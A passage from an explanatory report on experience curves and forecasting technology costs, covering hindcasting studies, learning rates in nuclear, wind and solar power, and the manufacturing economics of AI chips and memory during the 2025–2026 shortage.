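|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16% |
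| 10 | 0.1 | 7% |

The number of components doesn't affect the exponent, although a product with more of them takes longer to start following the curve. The cost of a machine with 1,000 loosely connected parts could fall faster than the cost of one with ten tightly connected parts. By contrast, Sinha and de Weck's measure of structural complexity rises with both the number of parts and the connections between them.

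In real designs, the clusters of components that must change together vary in size. A component can become cheaper through a trial that starts with it or with any other component that affects it, and the smallest cluster changed by such a trial largely determines how fast its cost falls. The components that improve most slowly eventually make up most of the product's cost and determine its learning rate. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-part design in which one component could change only as part of a cluster of four. The total cost stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly when a rare trial succeeded. An analyst with a few years of data from such a product could easily conclude that learning had stopped.

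The model assumes that engineers try changes at random and know nothing about physics or previous designs. It also keeps the connections fixed, although redesigning them is one of the main ways to simplify a product. Costs in the model can approach zero, but a real pump always needs some metal. Finally, cost depends on the number of trials, so the model gives Wright's law only if trials grow in proportion to units made.

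The model is also difficult to test. McNerney and colleagues propose counting the connections in many products and comparing the counts with the products' historical learning rates. But the count depends on whether the analyst divides a product into systems or individual parts, and γ is hard to measure on its own.

Other processes can produce the same curve. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) models a learner who meets different situations with different probabilities and gradually masters them. The level of learning is the chance that the learner has already mastered the next situation and not forgotten it. A worker deals with common problems early but may wait years to see a rare one, so progress slows. The model gives a power law, an exponential or an S-shaped curve, depending on how common each situation is and how the learner responds. With steady forgetting,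 learning stops short of complete mastery. If a worker has a 30% chance of mastering a situation in each period and a 10% chance of forgetting it, the level settles at 75%. A good fit to Wright's law is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation of it.

### Why some products learn faster

Recent studies of energy technology find slower learning in large, complex products, as the McNerney model would predict. Writing in *Nuclear energy* in 2026, Tang, Noll and colleagues used the characteristics of fusion power plants to estimate how fast their costs might fall. Earlier projections had assumed learning rates of 8% to 20%. The researchers concluded that 2% to 8% was more realistic, because fusion plants would be very large, extremely complex and partly customised for each site.

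At those rates, the 1,024th plant would cost 43% to 82% as much as the first, compared with 11% at a rate of 20%. Nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, so the estimate is based on other technologies with similar characteristics. Large size, complexity and customisation also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell how much each one slows learning.

A product's cost can also fall slowly because its makers don't share what they learn. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) examines electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main types use different materials and manufacturing processes. If makers doubled the cumulative output of one type five times and built none of the other, a single curve for all electrolysers with a 20% learning rate would predict that both types become 67% cheaper. Separate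 curves would predict no change for the type that nobody built, which is more plausible because no factory would have gained experience with it.

Trade barriers could split the learning further if Chinese and Western manufacturers stop exchanging equipment, staff and licences. Atouife and Jenkins also distinguish factory-made equipment from work done on site. A better way to make a solar panel can spread around the world, but experience with local permits, electricians and suppliers mostly stays where people acquired it. They cite rooftop solar in the United States, where non-equipment costs remain much higher than in Germany or Australia. Nuclear reactors have become more expensive worldwide as companies built more of them, though South Korea's record suggests that a country can learn from building its own.

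*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares forecasts based on worldwide deployment with forecasts based on each country's own deployment. For the national forecasts, it rejects separate learning rates for each country because forecasts with a single shared rate do just as well. Countries could therefore share a learning rate and still have very different costs, depending on how much experience each has.

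The choice of whose experience to count can matter more than the learning rate. Suppose the world has made a million units of a product, a new factory has made 1,000 of them, and the factory now makes another 1,000. At a 20% learning rate, its unit cost should fall by 20% if only its own experience counts, and by about 0.03% if it had already learned from everyone else's.

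## How accurate experience-curve forecasts have been

A formula can fit past costs well and still forecast badly, so a hindcast is a fairer test. The researcher picks a past year, forecasts later costs using only the data available then, and compares the forecasts with the actual costs. J. Doyne Farmer, a complexity scientist at Oxford, co-wrote the main hindcasting studies. Because these studies share an author and much of their data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

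### Six formulas and 62 products

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on 62 products, including chemicals, transistors, energy technologies and beer. Each product had 10 to 39 years of annual data on cost and production. The researchers fitted each formula to the data before a given year, forecast every later year in the record, and repeated this from other starting years. They measured errors as ratios, so a forecast of twice the actual cost counted the same as a forecast of half.

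| Formula | What cost depends on | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse, mainly at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | Large, erratic errors |

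"Moore's law" here means that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much manufacturers produce. Gordon Moore's original prediction was about the number of transistors on a chip.

The two formulas at the bottom of the table have an extra variable, which made their forecasts worse. Nordhaus's formula fit past costs well but predicted later ones poorly, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

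The other formulas differed little in accuracy. Errors varied about ten times as much between products as between formulas, so the choice of formula matters much less than the product being forecast.

Nagy and colleagues also made a real forecast, using data up to 2009. They expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error therefore grows from a factor of two after 11 years to a factor of about five after 21. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* gives an average solar cost of 9.7 cents across countries in 2022. That is inside the range for 2020 but well above the central forecast, although the two cover different kinds of solar system.

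### Why Wright's and Moore's laws give similar forecasts

As Clancy's solar example showed, steady rates of change in cost and cumulative production are enough to produce Wright's law. Sahal gave the resulting exponent in 1979:

b = yearly fall in log cost ÷ yearly growth in log cumulative production

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) report that the cost of solar panels fell by about 11% a year while cumulative production rose by about 37% a year. In logarithms, these are changes of 0.121 and 0.318. Dividing 0.121 by 0.318 gives an exponent of 0.38, equivalent to a learning rate of 23%, and fitting Wright's law directly gives the same exponent. The two methods also gave similar results for most of the other products in the study.

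Cumulative production grows steadily even when annual production does not, because one good or bad year changes the running total only slightly. Suppose annual production grows by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Lafond and colleagues' formula then gives the growth rate of cumulative production a standard deviation of only about 2 percentage points. Growth this steady makes cumulative production hard to distinguish from the passage of time on a graph.

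The two laws give different forecasts once growth slows. According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, solar and wind power would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at their current rates, so their growth has to slow before then. Moore's law gives a solar electricity cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible scenarios for slower growth.

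The hindcasts can't show which forecast to trust, because output rarely fell for any of the products in the data. Other evidence conflicts. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth that found Wright's law vastly better than a time trend, but they also cite work by Magee and colleagues on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

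### A random walk with drift

A forecast also needs a range. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide it should be for Moore's law, using a model called a random walk with drift:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + drift + random shock

In a random walk with drift, cost changes each year by an average amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The shock stays in the cost, whereas in an ordinary trend-line model a year of unusually high cost is only a temporary departure from the line. Random-walk forecasts therefore start from the latest cost, and their errors grow as shocks accumulate.

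The variance of the error, in logarithms, is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term, *τ*, comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecaster applies again in every future year. For a forecast ten years ahead, the terms are 10 and 3 with 33 past changes, but 10 and 20 with only five. When the record is that short, most of the variance comes from not knowing the trend.

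Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each using only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, so they cancel out less than independent shocks would. The researchers added a correction for this and chose its size to match the errors. The good match on overall size is therefore expected, but the same correction also worked at nearly every horizon, which is more impressive.

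Forecasts improved as the researchers used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall a little less than predicted, though fewer technologies had records long enough to check this.

### A ten-year forecast for solar panels

In 2013 solar panels cost $0.82 per watt. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in price, with a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. A forecast for 2023 takes four steps:

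1. The central forecast is $0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10), or $0.30.
2. The basic variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), or 0.29. The correction for related shocks raises it to 0.53.
3. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.53, or 0.73.
4. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which means dividing and multiplying the central forecast by about 4.2.

The range is therefore $0.07 to $1.26. Its top is 17 times its bottom and well above the 2013 price, even though prices had been falling for decades. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* reports an actual 2023 figure of about $0.26, in 2020 rather than 2013 dollars. The central forecast was very good, but one accurate forecast isn't enough to judge whether the range was the right width.

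The next table repeats the calculation for other horizons, and for a forecaster who had seen only five yearly changes with the same drift and volatility.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range, 33 past changes | 95% range, 5 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.20–$1.25 | $0.15–$1.63 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07–$1.26 | $0.04–$2.45 |
| 20 | $0.11 | $0.01–$1.07 | $0.002–$5.20 |

The last column is too narrow, if anything, because five changes are also too few to measure the volatility reliably.

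### Adding production to the forecast

Lafond and colleagues applied the same method to Wright's law. In their model, the expected change in cost depends on how much cumulative production grew, rather than on time alone. They tested it on 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out two with unsuitable production data.

The hindcasts comparing Wright's law with Moore's law used the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have. Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better, and the two usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

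Not knowing future production can add a large error. With the solar figures above, cost after ten years is 30% of its starting level if cumulative production keeps growing at its past rate, and 55% if the logarithmic growth rate halves. Faster growth also increases the error from the uncertain learning rate, because the forecaster applies that rate to far more doublings than the data covered. If past growth was steady and future growth is three times as fast, the *τ²/m* term becomes nine times as large.

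### Products that never became cheaper

All these tests favour products that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data, which excludes products that failed early. Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample is strongly biased because they took their data from experience curves that other researchers had already published.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, maize, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. Some of the 13 may have been improving too slowly or erratically to detect. Still, a forecaster with a new product can't know in advance whether it will improve like the 53 technologies they kept.

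The 53 products sometimes had setbacks too, and the measured errors include the resulting breaks in their trends. This supports the ranges for products that have already improved for some years, but gives little support for applying them to products that have not.

Nuclear power is the best-known example of cost rising with experience. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that construction cost per watt rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s, and at least doubled in France. They attribute the US increase to non-standard designs, more expensive labour and materials, and stricter regulation, and the French increase to larger, more complex reactors. In a later correction, they note that French auditors put the cost of recent construction above $10 per watt, while the paper's graph had used a cautious lower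 bound of $4.

Expert judgement did no better. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

The French nuclear programme suggests that standardisation does not guarantee learning. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, describes it as "negative learning by doing", meaning that costs rose as experience grew, even though France had central decision-making, stable regulation and a high degree of standardisation. Liu and colleagues argue that France gave up some of the benefit of standardisation in the 1980s, when it replaced a proven American design with a national one.

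In China, by contrast, costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to domestic suppliers, whose versions of some components cost half as much as imports, and to steady regulation and cheap state finance. Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* points out that the earlier American and French studies covered less than a third of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010. The institute favours nuclear power, but it is right about the sample. Reactor costs do not always rise with experience, and a learning rate from one country can wrongly predict whether costs will rise or fall in another.

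### Learning rates that change

A product's learning rate can change even if each part's learning rate stays the same. Suppose a machine costs $100, half for equipment whose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and half for installation whose cost never falls. The first doubling cuts the total cost by 10%, the sixth by about 5%, and the eleventh by about 2%.

A forecaster who saw only the first doubling would probably assume a learning rate of 10%. After two doublings, the forecast would be $81, close to the true cost of $82, but after ten it would be $35 when the true cost is $55. Early data therefore show almost no sign of a cost floor. Raw materials can create a floor, as installation can, and Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, considers such floors likely for clean energy technologies.

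Wind power seems to be approaching a cost floor. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, published in November 2026, separates the cost of a plant's main equipment from the cost of everything else needed to build it. For solar power, both have fallen by about 12% a year. For wind, turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the average cost of everything else has not fallen in almost three decades. Larger turbines generate cheaper electricity, but they are probably harder to install, which may have cancelled out any savings from experience in these other costs.

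If these trends continue, wind electricity will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off near $35. That floor depends on installation costs staying flat, and a single curve for the whole technology would miss it. Repeating the wind forecast without the most recent data gave statistically equivalent results, but there were too few data to validate the worldwide component trends separately.

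Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects*, found that treating economies of scale separately from learning explained the costs of power technologies better. They warn that a curve based on learning alone may also be too pessimistic about how much new technologies will improve. The earlier hindcasts are a reason not to rely on this too heavily, because the formula that combined cumulative with annual production explained past costs well enough but forecast poorly over long periods.

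Here, too, the forecast depends on whose experience is counted. Atouife and Jenkins calculate the effect for a newer type of electrolyser, using a learning rate of 20% throughout. The world has about 1 gigawatt of this type and about 24 gigawatts of all types combined. At that learning rate, halving the cost takes just over three doublings of whichever capacity is counted.

| Starting experience | Investment needed to cut cost from $600 to $300 per kilowatt |
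|---|---|
| The newer type only (about 1 GW) | about $3 billion |
| All electrolysers (about 24 GW) | about $60 billion |

This is a calculation, not a test against later costs, so it can't show which starting point is right.

### Prototype costs and selling prices

The first few units of a product are often handmade, and their cost may have little to do with the cost of factory production. Including them can badly distort a forecast based on a short record. In Farmer and Lafond's method, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last costs in the record. Suppose a product's factory cost falls from $100 to $59 over five years, or about 10% a year. If the record starts with a $200 prototype instead, the apparent fall is about 22% a year.

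Doubling the first cost lowers the forecast for ten years later from about $21 to $5. The forecast is four times too low because the forecaster has extended a five-year trend for ten years. With 33 yearly changes, the same mistake would make it only about 20% too low. None of the hindcasting studies tested prototypes separately, so it is safest to start the record with the first units made by the intended production method.

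Forecasts can also be wrong because they start from an outdated cost. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* compared its forecasts with about 570 scenarios from climate-policy models, and 85% of the scenarios had higher solar costs in 2040 than its central forecast. Many of the scenarios had started from a solar cost that was already too high. Correcting the starting costs removed most of the disagreement.

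Much of the hindcasting data consists of prices instead of costs. Farmer and Lafond argue that consistent cost data would probably make forecasts more accurate, so their tests understate how accurate forecasts can be. Their argument holds if margins only add noise, but margins can also have a trend. Suppose the garden pump's cost falls from $60 to $48.60 over two doublings, a learning rate of 10%, while new competitors push its price down from $90 to $60. The price curve has a learning rate of 18%. The extra fall came from the maker's margin, which can't keep shrinking.

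### A product with a few years of data

When a product has no useful record, modellers often borrow a learning rate from other technologies, as the National Academies' *Uses and Abuses of Learning, Experience, and Knowledge Curves* describes. These rates vary widely. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the middle half of the 51 technologies had learning rates between about 23% and 45%, while wind turbines had 5%. The 523 American wartime products averaged 7%. After five doublings of cumulative production, a 45% rate leaves 5% of the starting cost, a 23% rate leaves 27%, and a 7% rate leaves 70%.

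Some of the highest rates mean very little. Milk's rate is 83% because its measured performance improved by about 2% a year while cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year, a pace at which one doubling takes about a century. A borrowed rate should come from products whose production was growing quickly and whose manufacture and installation resemble those of the new product.

A few years of a product's own data are enough to forecast its cost and give a range around the forecast. Baumgärtner argues that statistical models beat the alternatives when data are plentiful but are a poor choice when data are scarce, and that expert surveys are most useful for products with little history. Farmer and Lafond recommend using both statistical models and expert surveys.

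Their data also allow a rough estimate of volatility from a short record. Technologies that improved faster were less predictable, and *K* was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For a product whose cost has fallen by about 10% a year for five years, *K* is roughly 0.10. The 95% forecast range for its cost is then 44% to 123% of today's cost after three years, and 10% to 140% after ten.

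By the same calculation, the cost has about a two-in-three chance of at least halving within ten years, about a one-in-five chance of falling by 80% or more, and about a 7% chance of being higher than it is today. These odds assume that the product will behave like the 53 technologies that improved, and that its first five years were not mostly a move from prototypes to a factory.

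## Why cost per kilogram fails for advanced electronics

An experience curve needs a starting cost, and cost per kilogram is a poor way to estimate one for a product full of chips. Apple's *iPhone 18 Pro Technical Specifications* lists the same weight, 211 grams, for all four storage capacities. According to Android Authority, the price runs from $1,199 for 256 gigabytes to $2,399 for 2 terabytes. The price per kilogram therefore doubles, from about $5,700 to $11,400, though only the storage differs.

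### How a chip's cost depends on its area

Chipmakers build circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, and then cut it into individual chips. Processing a wafer costs about the same whether it holds fifty chips or a thousand, and whether or not they work. So:

cost per good chip = wafer cost ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

Yield is the share of chips that work. The simplest way to estimate it is to assume that defects land on the wafer at random and that any defect ruins the chip it lands on. The average number of defects per chip is then its area times the defect density, and the chance of having none is

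yield = e^(−area × defect density)

*NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, by the research group Epoch AI, breaks down the production cost of the B200, a chip that NVIDIA sells for training and running AI models. The chip does its calculations on two silicon dies of about 800 mm² each. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer of these dies costs $17,000 and that the yield is between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%.

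For a die of that size, a 60% yield implies about 0.064 defects per square centimetre. The table uses this density to compare the large die with a 100 mm² chip, roughly the size of a phone's processor, made on the same kind of wafer. The chip counts allow for space lost at the wafer's round edge, and the masses assume the standard wafer thickness of 0.775 mm.

| | Small chip | Large die |
|---|---|---|
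| Area | 100 mm² | 800 mm² |
| Chips per wafer | 640 | 64 |
| Yield | 94% | 60% |
| Cost per good chip | $28 | $443 |
| Mass of silicon | 0.18 g | 1.4 g |
| Cost per kilogram | $157,000 | $306,000 |

The large die has eight times the area and mass of the small chip but costs about 16 times as much. Large dies waste more of the wafer at its edge, and a larger share of them contain a defect. The mass exponent is about 1.3 for bare silicon but below one for most hardware.

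This exponent isn't useful for forecasting the cost of a finished product, because silicon makes up so little of the product's mass. The two chips differ by $415 and 1.3 grams, but a slightly thicker metal lid could add the same mass for a few cents.

Nor does mass reveal which manufacturing process a chipmaker used. A blank 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams. Supply-chain sources cited by the market research firm TrendForce put the price of a finished wafer at $25,000 to $27,000 for the 3-nanometre process and about $30,000 for the newer 2-nanometre one. (These names label generations of technology and no longer correspond to the size of any part of the chip.)

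The yield formula is a simplification. Real defects tend to cluster, so more large dies escape damage than the formula predicts. Makers can also switch off a faulty section and sell the chip as a cheaper model. But cost still depends heavily on yield. The large die costs $664 at the lowest yield in Epoch AI's range and $379 at the highest.

### Packaging, memory, testing and design

The two calculating dies account for less than 15% of the B200's manufacturing cost.

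| Part of the cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Memory | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | about $1,000 |
| Calculating dies | $900 |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and final testing | about $500 |

The last figure is what remains of the $6,400 total. The memory is 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, at about $15 a gigabyte.

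Using two dies instead of one large die saves silicon. By the formula, a single 1,600 mm² die would have a yield of 36% and cost about $1,750, roughly twice as much as the pair. The machines that print circuits also can't expose an area that large in one step. But using two dies makes packaging more expensive, because the manufacturer has to connect them to each other and to the memory.

If a package fails its test, the manufacturer can't recover the dies or memory inside. A packaging yield of 80% therefore raises the cost of dies and memory from $3,800 to $4,750 per working chip. The extra $950 is close to Epoch AI's estimate, which has a range of $420 to $1,700.

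Testing the dies before packaging them avoids a much larger loss. If the manufacturer packaged untested dies with a 60% yield, both dies would work in only 36% of packages. The dies and memory would then cost about $9,500 per working chip instead of $3,800, even if packaging never failed.

Epoch AI's total leaves out design, which is a non-recurring cost. According to 3DTested, NVIDIA's chief executive has said the company spent more than $10 billion on its modern chip designs. Epoch AI assumes that NVIDIA ships 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. If NVIDIA spent the whole $10 billion on that generation, design would add $2,000 to $2,200 per chip. A company that made only 50,000 chips with an equally expensive design would have to recover $200,000 from each one. The masks, which are stencils for printing each layer of the circuit, are another non-recurring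 cost.

### Price per kilogram and cost per kilogram

The B200 sells for a reported $30,000 to $40,000, so NVIDIA's margin on the chip alone is about 80%. Its real margin is probably lower, because it sells most of these chips inside servers and racks with less profitable parts. The company's overall margin is about 73%. A forecaster who mistook a $35,000 price for the manufacturing cost would overestimate that cost by a factor of 5.5. If competition cut the margin to 50%, the price would fall to $12,800 even if the manufacturing cost stayed the same.

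NVIDIA lists the mass of a board with eight B200 GPUs as 32 kg, including its heat sinks and the chips that connect the GPUs. The 16 compute dies account for about 23 grams of that.

A rack holds 72 such processors, along with networking and cooling equipment. The bank Morgan Stanley estimates a price of about $7.8 million for NVIDIA's VR200 rack and $4 million for its predecessor, the GB300, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. PC Gamer points out that these are the prices cloud companies pay, not NVIDIA's own costs.

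Estimates of a GB300 rack's price vary. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* gives about $5 million, based on recent purchase orders, while a source told Tom's Hardware that the price is $6 million to $6.5 million. The rack's mass is also uncertain. HPE lists 4,161 lb, or about 1,900 kg, for a fully loaded rack of a related NVIDIA system that uses the same rack design.

The washing machine's price and mass in the table are round numbers for a typical household model. The board's price is eight times the price of one B200 and excludes the board's other parts.

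| Product | Price | Mass | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | $700 | 70 kg | $10 |
| GB300 rack | $4.0–6.5 million | about 1,900 kg | $2,100–3,400 |
| VR200 rack | $7.8 million | about 1,900 kg | $4,100 |
| iPhone 18 Pro, 256 GB | $1,199 | 0.211 kg | $5,700 |
| Board with eight B200s | $240,000–320,000 | 32 kg | $7,500–10,000 |
| iPhone 18 Pro, 2 TB | $2,399 | 0.211 kg | $11,400 |

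All the computing products cost more per kilogram than an Airbus A321neo, which costs about $1,160/kg. At the washing machine's price per kilogram, the cheaper iPhone would cost $2.11.

A board of eight B200s has a higher price per kilogram than the basic iPhone 18 Pro, but the phone appears to cost twice as much per kilogram to make. Gotechtor cites a projection by the research firm TechInsights that the phone's parts would cost about $726, or $3,400 per kilogram. The eight B200s cost about $51,000 to make, or $1,600 per kilogram of board. That figure leaves out the board's switches, heat sinks and other shared parts, which would have to cost almost $59,000 for the board to match the phone's cost per kilogram.

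### More computation from a similar mass

People buy AI chips to do calculations, so a chip's functional cost, such as dollars per unit of computing speed, is usually more informative than its cost per kilogram. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* describes a board with eight H100s, the generation before the B200. The speeds below are peak figures in petaFLOPS, or thousands of trillions of calculations per second. Using more bits lets the chip store each number more precisely.

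| | Eight H100s | Eight B200s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 24 kg | 32 kg | +33% |
| 16-bit speed | 16 | 36 | +125% |
| Speed at the lowest precision listed | 32 (8-bit) | 144 (4-bit) | +350% |
| 64-bit speed | 0.54 | 0.30 | −45% |
| Memory | 640 GB | 1,440 GB | +125% |

The difference in mass almost disappears in a complete server. Lenovo's *Mechanical specifications* gives about 90 kg for a server with H100s or the similar H200s, and about 92 kg for the same server with B200s. The linear mass model would therefore predict a cost difference of about 2%.

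At the height of demand, the H100 also sold for $30,000 to $40,000. If both chips cost $35,000, the price per petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision falls by 56%, from $17,500 to about $7,800. At the lowest precision listed, it falls by 78%. For the 64-bit calculations that many scientific simulations need, it rises by 82%, because the newer board is slower at them. Whether computation has become cheaper therefore depends on the kind of computation.

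In this comparison the price per kilogram also fell, by 25%, but for whole racks it rose. The GB200, an earlier rack than the GB300, costs $2.8 million to $3.4 million, according to Tom's Hardware. NVIDIA says the VR200 can train AI models with a quarter as many processors as earlier systems. Both racks have 72 processors, so one VR200 should replace about four GB200s, which would cost $11.2 million to $13.6 million. At $7.8 million, the VR200 cuts the price of the same training work by 30% to 43%. If the two racks weigh about the same, the VR200's price per kilogram is 2.3 to 2.8 times the GB200's.

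The saving is larger for some other tasks. NVIDIA reports that the new rack cuts the cost of generating text with one particular model by 90% compared with the GB200.

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* puts the chip's current rental price at $1.73 to $2.60 an hour, depending on the type of provider. At the chip's peak 16-bit speed, one petaFLOPS costs 38 to 58 cents an hour. Real workloads run below peak speed, and a customer whose chip sits idle half the time pays twice as much for each useful calculation. Wing VC argues that the cost of computation depends more on how fully buyers use a rack and how long it stays useful than on the rack's purchase price.

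### What memory makers learned

Memory chips provided some of the best early evidence on learning, because competing manufacturers make nearly identical products and a new generation arrives every few years. In 1994 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow published a study of seven generations of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, sold between 1974 and 1992. They found an average learning rate of 20%.

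Irwin and Klenow found that a manufacturer learned about three times as much from making an extra chip itself as from a competitor making one. Manufacturers learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones. Little of the experience carried over from one generation of chip to the next.

Much of this learning consists of raising yield, and the yield formula shows why the gains eventually run out. If engineers cut the defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 per square centimetre, the yield of a 100 mm² die rises from 61% to 90%, which lowers its cost by a third. The yield of an 800 mm² die rises from 2% to 45%, and its cost falls by 96%.

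Once 90% of the small chips work, removing every remaining defect would save only another 10%. Further savings must come from cheaper processing or a new generation, and a new generation usually starts with more defects. A forecaster who extends one generation's early learning rate through several more doublings of production can therefore predict more savings than better yield can provide.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

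Memory prices have since risen sharply because demand from AI data centres created a shortage in 2025 and 2026. This raised the cost of many products without changing their mass. *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, gives TrendForce's figures for DRAM contract prices, which rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, with a further 20% rise expected in the fourth. At those rates, fourth-quarter prices would be about three times their first-quarter level.

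Phones show the effect on finished products. Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026) estimates the cost of parts for phones launched in 2026 and compares it with the cost for similar phones launched a year earlier. In the second quarter, parts cost 70% more for cheap phones, 52% more for mid-range ones and nearly 50% more for premium ones. Memory accounted for almost all of the increase in cheap phones.

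A simple calculation gives a similar result. The Korean reporter 황 (2026), in *메모리값 급등에 저가폰 부품원가 비중 54%⋯1년 새 2.7배 ↑*, cites Counterpoint's estimate that memory made up 20% of the cost of a cheap phone's parts in the third quarter of 2025 and 54% a year later. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) says memory costs rose by nearly 300% in a year, or almost fourfold. If $20 of every $100 of parts goes on memory and its price rises fourfold, the parts cost $160, and memory makes up half of that. (IDC's own figure for memory's share is higher, at over 65%, perhaps because it counts cheaper phones.)

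The 12 gigabytes of DRAM in the iPhone 17 Pro cost about $39. TechInsights projects that the same amount would cost $145 in the iPhone 18 Pro, and that the cost of the basic model's storage would rise from $13 to $51. These two increases account for the entire projected rise in the cost of the phone's parts, from $582 to $726.

Memory also rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, before the steepest price increases. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory and storage chips will take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

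The VR200's memory costs about $2 million, 435% more than the GB300's. Part of that increase comes from quantity, since the VR200 rack contains about $1 million of storage chips that earlier racks mostly lacked. Someone comparing two products during a shortage has to separate the amount of memory from its price per gigabyte.

A higher memory price raises the phone maker's costs, but most of the increase is margin for the memory maker. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose by 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Counterpoint attributes the growth more to prices than to shipments. The same chip is unlikely to have become several times as expensive to make. An analyst who fitted an experience curve to these prices could wrongly conclude that memory makers had become less efficient at production.

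A cost forecast for a product launching in 2030 should assume neither that 2026 memory prices will last nor that they will soon return to 2024 levels. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports quarterly forecasts for 2027 that add up to a further increase of 8% to 31%. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around mid-2027.

### Whether transistors are still getting cheaper

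For decades, each new manufacturing process increased the number of transistors on a wafer faster than the wafer's price, so each transistor became cheaper. It is less clear that this still happens with the most advanced processes.

The disagreement is partly about prices that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes these chips for NVIDIA and Apple, doesn't publish. One report put a 3-nanometre wafer at around $20,000 and a 2-nanometre wafer at over 50% more. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki used those figures to argue that the long fall in cost per transistor had reached a turning point. TrendForce's supply-chain sources put the 3-nanometre wafer at $25,000 to $27,000, which makes the increase 10% to 20%. PhoneArena concluded that the cost per transistor would not rise if the increase was well below 50%.

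The answer also depends on how many more transistors fit on the wafer. TSMC has advertised about 15% higher density for its first 2-nanometre process than for its 3-nanometre one.

| Increase in wafer price | Change in cost per transistor with 15% more transistors |
|---|---|
| 11% ($27,000 to $30,000) | −3% |
| 20% ($25,000 to $30,000) | +4% |
| 50% ($20,000 to $30,000) | +30% |

At the more moderate prices, the cost per transistor now changes little. A new process also tends to have a lower yield at first, which raises the cost of each working transistor. TSMC's A16 process, which follows its 2-nanometre one, may raise the cost per transistor further. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* mentions a rumoured price of $45,000 for an A16 wafer. At that price, the wafer would need 50% more transistors than a 2-nanometre one to keep the cost of each transistor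 the same.

The cost per calculation can keep falling even if transistors don't get cheaper. NVIDIA's H100 and B200 are made with closely related processes, but the B200 has about twice as much logic silicon, so most of its extra 16-bit speed comes from having more transistors. Buyers paid less per calculation because NVIDIA sold them two dies for about what it had charged for one. NVIDIA could afford this because logic dies cost about $450 each and its margins were near 80%. Lower-precision arithmetic further reduced the cost per calculation for AI models that can use it.

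### Parts whose cost still follows their mass

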